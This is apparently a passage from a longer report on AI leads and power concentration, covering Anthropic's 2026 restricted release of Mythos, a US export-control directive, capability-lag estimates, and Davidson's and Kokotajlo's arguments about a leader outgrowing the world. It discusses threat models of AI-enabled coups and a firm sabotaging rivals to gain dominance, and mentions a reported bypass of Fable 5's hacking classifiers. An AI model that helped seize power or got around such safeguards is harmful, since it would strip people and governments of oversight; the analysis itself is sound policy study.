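The current situation differs from Karnofsky's scenario. No company has a clear lead like Magma's, which is at least six months, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. AI already does a substantial part of the research at one leading company, and governments have begun to intervene, as they did with the export controls of June 2026. Defensive deployment has also begun through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of a restricted model to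 secure their software.

Karnofsky built the scenario around a single major decision because that is easier to analyse, but he thought developers might really face a long series of small ones, each about a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than those already in use. This would make it harder for an outside body to limit the leader. IAIA could prepare to intervene in a single major decision, but it would have trouble explaining why it should stop one small release when it had not stopped the earlier ones.

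## Mythos and Fable, 2026: a leader's deployment window in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to sell to the public, and gave it only to organisations it chose. Within three months, the company had put a version of a newer model on general sale with safeguards, and the US government had forced that version offline three days after launch and then let it return. Like Karnofsky's Magma, Anthropic believed it was ahead and shared selectively. But it had no trusted international agency to advise it, and its own government overruled its decision to launch publicly.

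### April to June: Anthropic picks the users

To break into a system, a hacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, rated Mythos Preview above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security.

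Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful people.

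Anthropic expanded access to Mythos at its own pace. In mid-April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks were about to be admitted. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced invitations to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet requirements set by the company.

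On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of defenders, mostly existing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguard good enough for a public release. Nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, it thought its new safeguards were good enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

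### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular AI model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

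Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted him to act. He cited a 2018 law that lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

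Lawyers doubted that the law gave the Commerce Department this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told industry that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

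Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that recalling a product over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

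Anthropic later tested eight other models on the most serious item in the Amazon report, an exploit for a single flaw. All eight could produce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, Chinese and Russian intelligence could get elsewhere anything that switching off Fable 5 denied them. This argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards and had been advertised by Anthropic as the world's strongest model for cybersecurity. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gave the department some factual basis for its fear.

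Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it. These events don't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but a company in Anthropic's position would have had trouble telling whether it was.

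### The terms of the return

The first of two steps to restore access came on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions then had access, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in force for everyone else. So for a few days the Commerce Department, not Anthropic, decided which organisations could use the model to defend themselves.

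The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

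Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It promised designated officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for government research. After the controls ended, it still coordinated with the government on which further partners, American or foreign, could have Mythos 5, whereas in April it had made such choices alone.

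The company also gained from the settlement. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and the leading companies are now proposing one. If officials adopt it, those companies will have influenced how governments judge their products, an influence that could outlast any technical lead.

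### OpenAI and Moonshot

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of Lutnick's second letter. The government had asked for the restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what his company considered optimal, and OpenAI described it as a short-term step towards general release.

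Both companies were working under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It invites developers to show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, but after 12 June developers could see what might happen if they declined.

By October, Anthropic had turned its partner list into something closer to a licensing system. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers of access, and the Glasswing members moved into one of them. This is fairer than choosing partners in private because anyone who qualifies can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

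The Chinese developer Moonshot staged its release differently. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot could cut off a dangerous user before it published the weights, but once people have downloaded them, neither the developer nor any government can take the model back.

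### How far ahead was Mythos?

The research group Epoch AI made the most careful public estimate of Mythos's lead. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so at the earlier pace a model this good would have been expected around November.

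Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival was smaller than its lead over the trend, because the rival was also ahead of the trend. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Epoch AI estimates that it was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The trend would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, a gap of about three and a half months. The intervals are so wide that the real gap could have been anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year.

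In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. If so, the lead lasted about five weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI thinks people made similar claims about the ordinary GPT-5.5 because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and because some tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On one harder test, a simulated attack on a network, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other model succeeded.

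The evidence is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase may partly reflect heavier use rather than a better model, since Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. These improvements still save defenders a good deal of time.

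By October, Mythos had lost its lead in writing exploits on at least one of the tests where it had stood out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the model of that name on ExploitBench, which asks models to attack known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, found that GPT-6 Astra also beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on many general measures at its launch. But in October, as Willison reports, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 an overall score of 58, compared with 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

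### How far behind are open-weight models?

A rival company can use classifiers to stop hackers from misusing its models. Open-weight models matter more for defence, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the time it takes open-weight models to catch up with the frontier as time to prepare. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. Epoch AI has published several estimates of the lag, collected in *Open-weight models*.

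| Estimate | Skills covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |

The spread comes partly from the skill being tested and partly from the kind of test. In AISI's short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but in simulated attacks with dozens of steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI cannot tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked some hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing in long tasks.

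The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on public tests with scores on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true factor may be smaller, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the models' scores.

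The gap can also change within weeks. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Artificial Analysis scored it three points below the best closed model and above GPT-6 Astra. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same model in the same week. Both figures can be right because the closed models kept improving while Kimi caught up with their earlier level.

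The typical lag between closed and open models may be a poor guide to when open models will match Mythos. AISI's two open models matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the larger jumps of April. If its range of 4 to 7 months did apply, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November.

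Mythos Preview also shows how much these estimates can miss by leaving out unreleased models. Dozens of organisations used it for nine weeks while it was not on public sale. Anthropic had also been using it for weeks before 7 April, while hardly anyone outside the company knew how capable it was. OpenAI may likewise have had a better model than GPT-5.5 in April, in which case Anthropic was less far ahead than it looked, or not ahead at all.

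### Did Anthropic decide who would be safe?

For two months a private company chose which organisations could use the best available tool to search their systems for security flaws, and no law governed its choice. A hospital, or the power company of a small country, had no right to access, and by May large companies and governments around the world were pressing for it. A state that needs a foreign company's permission to secure its own networks is to that extent dependent on that company. The June directive made such states dependent on the US government as well, and some European legislators called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

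Anthropic also knew, for a time, about thousands of serious vulnerabilities in other people's software. It reported them to the maintainers and promised to publish details only after a fix was available. A company with other intentions could have kept the vulnerabilities secret, and outsiders would have had trouble finding out.

Still, the protection reached far beyond the partners, because fixing a flaw in Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. Those without access could not use the model to search their own private code and internal networks, which was a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than having no protection.

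The case for Anthropic's restricted release is that every alternative looked worse. Selling Mythos Preview to anyone in April would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and attackers need only one hole. Withholding it from everyone would have left the holes open until a less careful developer caught up. Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't work for Anthropic, argued on the day of the announcement that the restriction was necessary to give the industry time (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Partners had found 10,000 flaws by June, which suggests they used the time, although some of those flaws may not have been fixed.

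Less than seven months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone with a modest budget could do some of the work that had worried the company. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attacks at that price put defenders who take weeks to install updates at risk.

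Some security professionals thought from the start that the alarm was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but saw little evidence that it would change what attackers achieve in practice (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). If he is right, Glasswing provided less safety than its supporters believe, and Anthropic held less power over everyone else than its critics fear.

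On balance the restriction seems justified, and the short window makes it easier to accept, but it doesn't address the complaint about who chose the list. Anthropic could have published its criteria in April or asked an outside body to draw up the list. It suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over such projects. That would be worth arranging before the next such model, because nobody will want to spend weeks setting up a committee while serious security holes remain unpatched.

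### A smaller coalition for a coup

A model like Mythos might also make it easier to seize power. People attempting a coup need to time it well and keep everyone else from reacting for long enough, but they rarely need to defeat the whole army. Disabling communications or military systems at the right moment used to take many skilled people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If a model can find and exploit flaws in those systems, a handful of conspirators may be enough. The danger grows as armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons that a hacker could disable or capture.

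One reply is that such abilities spread within months, so no group would have them to itself for long, and defenders would have them too. This is a good reply to the fear that the leading company, or someone inside it, will gain lasting power through hacking alone. But as the abilities spread, more small groups could attempt an attack. Whether this is worse than a monopoly depends mostly on how quickly the owners of critical systems fix vulnerabilities, a process Glasswing was meant to speed up.

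A short lead also limits an attacker less than it limits a business. Sotala argued that a lead in one skill could be enough if a single strike decided the outcome, and three and a half months is plenty of time for a single strike, though a successful hacker would still have to govern the country afterwards. The available tests don't show that Mythos could have carried out such a strike against a well-defended state. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

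### What one case can show

Anthropic's power turned out to be narrow. It could decide who used its model, which for a while mattered to banks and governments, but this did not enable it to resist a letter from the Commerce Department, though many lawyers doubted the letter's legal basis. The company switched off its best product within hours, sent technical staff to negotiate almost daily, and accepted conditions on its future models. According to Bove, it was worth nearly a trillion dollars and was preparing to list its shares, which gave it more to lose from a long fight. A company planning to go public is perhaps easier to discipline than one that earns enough from using its AI internally to do without customers and investors.

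The government acted quickly, but it could control only some of the models that mattered. It could stop an American company from serving foreigners, and in practice from serving anyone, but it could do nothing about the copies of Kimi K2.7 already on people's computers. According to Anthropic, that model could produce the same exploit. Export controls therefore restrict the leader more than the foreign companies behind it. While Fable 5 was offline, its users had a reason to try a competitor.

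The directive restricted only foreign nationals, so it did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company. To limit what a leader gains from internal use, a government would need different powers, such as a right to inspect. The agreement of 30 June is only a small step toward such powers.

Anthropic's window lasted between five weeks and about six months over OpenAI, and probably more than six months over open-weight models at the hardest tasks. These periods start at the announcement on 7 April, so they exclude the weeks of private use before it. Anthropic gained nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage from this lead, and by October OpenAI was ahead on several measures.

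This offers little reassurance. The public knows about Mythos because Anthropic announced it, warned people about it and let outsiders test it. A developer that meant to exploit such a lead would have said nothing, as Kokotajlo's leading companies do when they "go quiet". Cases where a leader behaves badly and hides it successfully would not appear in the record, so the recorded cases will make leaders look more cooperative, and their leads shorter, than they really are.

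## Davidson's argument that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A country whose economy grew faster than all the others for long enough would end up with almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Such growth need not break any international norm, so rivals might have trouble deciding when they should resist.

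### Why the larger economy pulls away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one now, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Under superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger, so the larger economy grows faster and its relative lead increases. Davidson expects this kind of growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can take over physical as well as mental work. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce the means to make still more.

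His charts use a simple equation for each economy's output:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The economy's yearly growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice the size has twice the growth rate. When t reaches 1/(k·Y0), the denominator is zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so at best the equation describes a period of acceleration before some limit slows growth.

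Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else, acting as a single economy, has 40%. The two sides don't trade or learn from each other. World output starts at 100, and k is 1/1,800, which makes the leader's output reach infinity in year 30.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's yearly growth rate | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.3% | 40 | 60% |
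| 15 | 120 | 6.7% | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 33% | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 333% | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world gets richer throughout and nearly triples its output by the end. The shift is also easy to miss at first, since the leader gains only seven percentage points in the first 15 years but 12 in the last 2.7 years.

Both economies follow the same growth curve. The others take 15 years to reach the leader's starting output and remain 15 years behind, but as growth speeds up, that lag produces a much larger gap in output. In a similar calculation by Davidson, a leader whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. Kokotajlo's two cars follow the same pattern when each relies on its own engine,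 with the gap in seconds staying the same while the distance grows.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. No economic data imply that the leader's output would take off in year 30 or follow this equation at all. A single equation also cannot show when a temporary lead turns into dominance. Sytsma models that transition in more detail for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

### Could output really grow that fast?

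Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *The AI industrial explosion* says they expect a few percentage points at best, similar to the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed an earlier report in which Davidson considered growth about ten times as fast as the last century's average. Jones found that figure implausible because the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

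The strongest argument for fast growth rests on data about how industries supply one another. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the rest. He calculates how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. In response to objections like Jones's, he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to it.

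Binder's result depends on AI being able to do human work at a competitive cost, an assumption many economists reject. Even if it can, he expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, because there are few robots to start with and the machine tools for making more are scarce. *The industrial explosion* estimates that, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

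These calculations support rapid growth, but they don't show that it would be superexponential. In Binder's model, the maximum growth rate is the same for a large economy as for a small one, because two factories don't copy themselves any faster than one does. A leader therefore gains by starting early, but its size gives it no further advantage. Binder says a two-year head start means four times the production. A head start of 4.4 months, the typical lag of open-weight models in Mozilla's data, would mean only about 29% more. For the gap to keep widening as it does in the table, technology must improve faster where there is more production. Binder expects technology to change radically after a few doublings but leaves this out of his figures.

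Dominance might not require 98% of world output. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which could be enough for military dominance. In the table, the leader is twice as large as everyone else combined by year 15. But size is a poor measure of technology when countries share what they know. The American economy is three doublings larger than the British one, which would imply a 90-year lead at 30 years per doubling, but the United States has no such lead.

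### Trade, and the need for half the world's output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Two countries that trade extensively grow together, so the equation should apply to the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% formed a bloc and everyone got AGI at the same time, the bloc would outgrow the United States. Under the equation, American output would have risen by only half by the time the bloc's output became infinite.

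A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then outgrow outsiders even if it refused to trade with them, so it is in a strong position to demand good terms if it does trade. A country with 25% can't easily negotiate trade deals that take it past half, because if talks fail, its share of world output shrinks until it is negligible. Davidson notes that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

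The threshold of one half assumes that both sides have the same k and begin to accelerate at the same time. A leader with 40% of output would still outgrow the rest of the world if its k were more than 1.5 times everyone else's, which might be the case while only the leader had AGI.

Davidson uses Britain's history to argue that AI could give one country more than half of world output. Between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now one to three. If AI multiplied American output eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would become eight to three, giving the United States about 70% of the total. The same calculation would raise China's share from about 20% to two-thirds. Davidson thinks China might do especially well if developing the most powerful AI requires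 a massive industrial build-up. He and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows.

The British precedent is weaker than it looks, because Britain's share of world output took 400 years to rise, much of that before the steam engine, and never came near half. By 1900 the American economy was larger than Britain's, although the United States had industrialised later. The precedent shows that the first country to adopt a new technology can greatly increase its share, but also that others can copy the technology and overtake it.

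An alliance might reach half of world output without any such rise. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares total 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if almost any member left.

### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and specialised suppliers in many other countries. A leader that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these firms know.

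Davidson replies that the leader could absorb the loss. Suppose the United States has more than half of world output after AGI, and a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of what it was. The American share doesn't change, so the United States is still on course to outgrow the rest. Its ability to survive without trade might also persuade other countries to accept a trade deal that avoids the loss and leaves the United States ahead. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one, and that American growth would slow for a while but output would never fall.

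Under Davidson's equation, how much a break in trade delays the leader depends heavily on when it comes. Losing two-thirds of its output in year 0 would delay the take-off of the leader in the table by 60 years, while the same loss in year 29.7 would delay it by about seven months. This supports his view that a country might accept a short period of slower growth for lasting dominance, but only once growth is already extremely fast. Before then, the leader has to keep trading with the countries it hopes to outgrow. The assumption that everyone suffers equally also favors the leader, which might lose access to ASML while its rivals kept it.

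### German factories run by American AI

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the leader can copy technology that the leader had to discover. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Customers who rent access to a model can train their own systems on its output, and a country that buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

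Commerce would spread the technology even without spies. Suppose American companies lead in AGI. They have plenty of mental labour to sell, but it is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore teach German workers to build better robots with their existing machines. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. The new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. Much the same would happen in other countries, so most of the new industry would grow outside the United States.

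A single American AI company could charge much more for its services and might capture most of the gains. Davidson also asks, without answering, whether American firms could buy up the world's factories over time or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy their technology.

To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to forbid many sales that both the buyer and the seller wanted. Selling advanced robots makes the American seller richer, but the buyer's country also learns how to make them, which the seller has no reason to take into account. A ban would leave the United States poorer in the short run and might hand the business to Chinese companies. It would also offend Americans who value free trade and don't want to impoverish other democracies. Davidson thinks a country might impose such a ban if a small group had seized control of it in a coup. He thinks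 it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

The export controls of June 2026 covered two models and lasted less than three weeks. A policy of outgrowing the world would have to restrict many more products for years.

Diffusion could also be slower than in the past. In a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Stanford economist Phil Trammell discussed why poorer countries might stop catching up with richer ones after full automation. Many countries that caught up began by selling products made with cheap labour, and robots could take that opportunity away. This would hurt poor countries more than Germany, which already has factories.

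### Kokotajlo's reply: the leader keeps its best technology

Kokotajlo objected that Davidson had given diffusion too much weight. He repeated his 2019 argument that leaks and imitation would not speed up along with research, and added that a product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had worked out how it was made. He also said that spies would have no human researchers to recruit once AI systems did all the research. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because a copier can use AI too and has a finished product to study.

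The disagreement depended on which AI systems the followers would have. Davidson had imagined Germany using American AI, or Chinese AI that was only somewhat worse. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best AI and physical technology in house and sell the second best, which would be far better than anything its competitors offered. Foreigners could buy these systems but could not use them to catch up unless the leader allowed it. He thought a lead of months might be enough even for a fairly small country, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

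Davidson accepted part of this. He estimated that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much smarter. Germany might then be unable to use Chinese AI to copy American products quickly enough. But he expects the explosion to slow down eventually, and followers would then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years after that, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software explosion and the building of robots and factories to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half of the industry that matters by the time its rivals' AI is good enough.

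They also disagreed about suppliers. ASML could reject the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a leader with vastly superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data or lure away its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep their most valuable knowledge on offline computers and in employees' heads. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals and remain the only seller, in which case ASML would gain nothing by waiting.

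Davidson seems right that competition matters more than the speed of copying. In 2026 Anthropic kept its best model from most customers, as Kokotajlo would predict, but OpenAI had a model close to it within weeks or months. A leader can hold back its best technology for a long time only if customers can't get something comparable elsewhere. Kokotajlo's conclusion is plausible in the world he describes, where there is a single supplier.

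### A precedent for later splits

The last objection is that the members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear one another. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. By the equation, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing the others.

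Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them:

- They might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and no smaller group within it would have an equally good reason to break away.
- AI might help the members make binding promises never to split.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

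Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and government the most persuasive, but the argument from government does not apply to an alliance. By his figures, the United States produces almost exactly half the output of the alliance he describes. If AI raised the American share at all, the United States could then outgrow its allies, so they would have to rely on its goodwill or obtain guarantees before they joined.

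### Using space to make a lead permanent

Growth on Earth must eventually slow as technology approaches its limits. Countries that had fallen behind could then catch up, even if the leader had 90% of world output. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest of these resources is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously.

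The leader would not need to take more than its share. If it had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its proportion would stay the same, but its advantage would now consist of resources, which others can't copy. A country with 60% of output could also use space to become dominant if it could seize more than 90% of the energy, but Davidson doesn't know whether it could. Other countries would see the danger and try to claim their own part, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

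*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first to move would have a large advantage. Its example is a company that mines asteroids and uses the material to build solar collectors around the sun, which then power more mining. After four years, the collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. If the company had spent $500 million at the start, a rival would then have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first mover could also build closer to the sun and shade its rivals' collectors.

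These figures assume a rival that waits four years and then uses the same technology, but any country able to build such machines would have good reason to start at once. The essay suggests that the first mover might pass the project off as ordinary mining for a while, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working. One reader objected that the required research would be larger than the Apollo programme and therefore hard to hide. Davidson also doubts that space would be decisive, because he suspects Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could be dominant before it left the planet.

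Current law is unlikely to stop the project. According to the essay, every step is legal, and American law already allows companies to mine asteroids. The Space Review's *Space mining* describes the legal position as uncertain and suggests that international rules could keep a single country or company from gaining too much power in space. Such rules would be easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who would benefit from not having them.

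### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He finds this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate AI research and then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, counting AI and humans together.

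To produce more than half of world output, the leader would also need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy half of that, so the leader would have to build equipment that makes more equipment, and do so before anyone else had comparable AI.

Davidson supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for nine more months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2^9, to $512 trillion, which is more than the $400 trillion everyone else owns. But he himself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Even doubling every two months would give it just $23 trillion. With a one-year doubling time,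 it would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years to overtake everyone else, and longer if their capital grew too.

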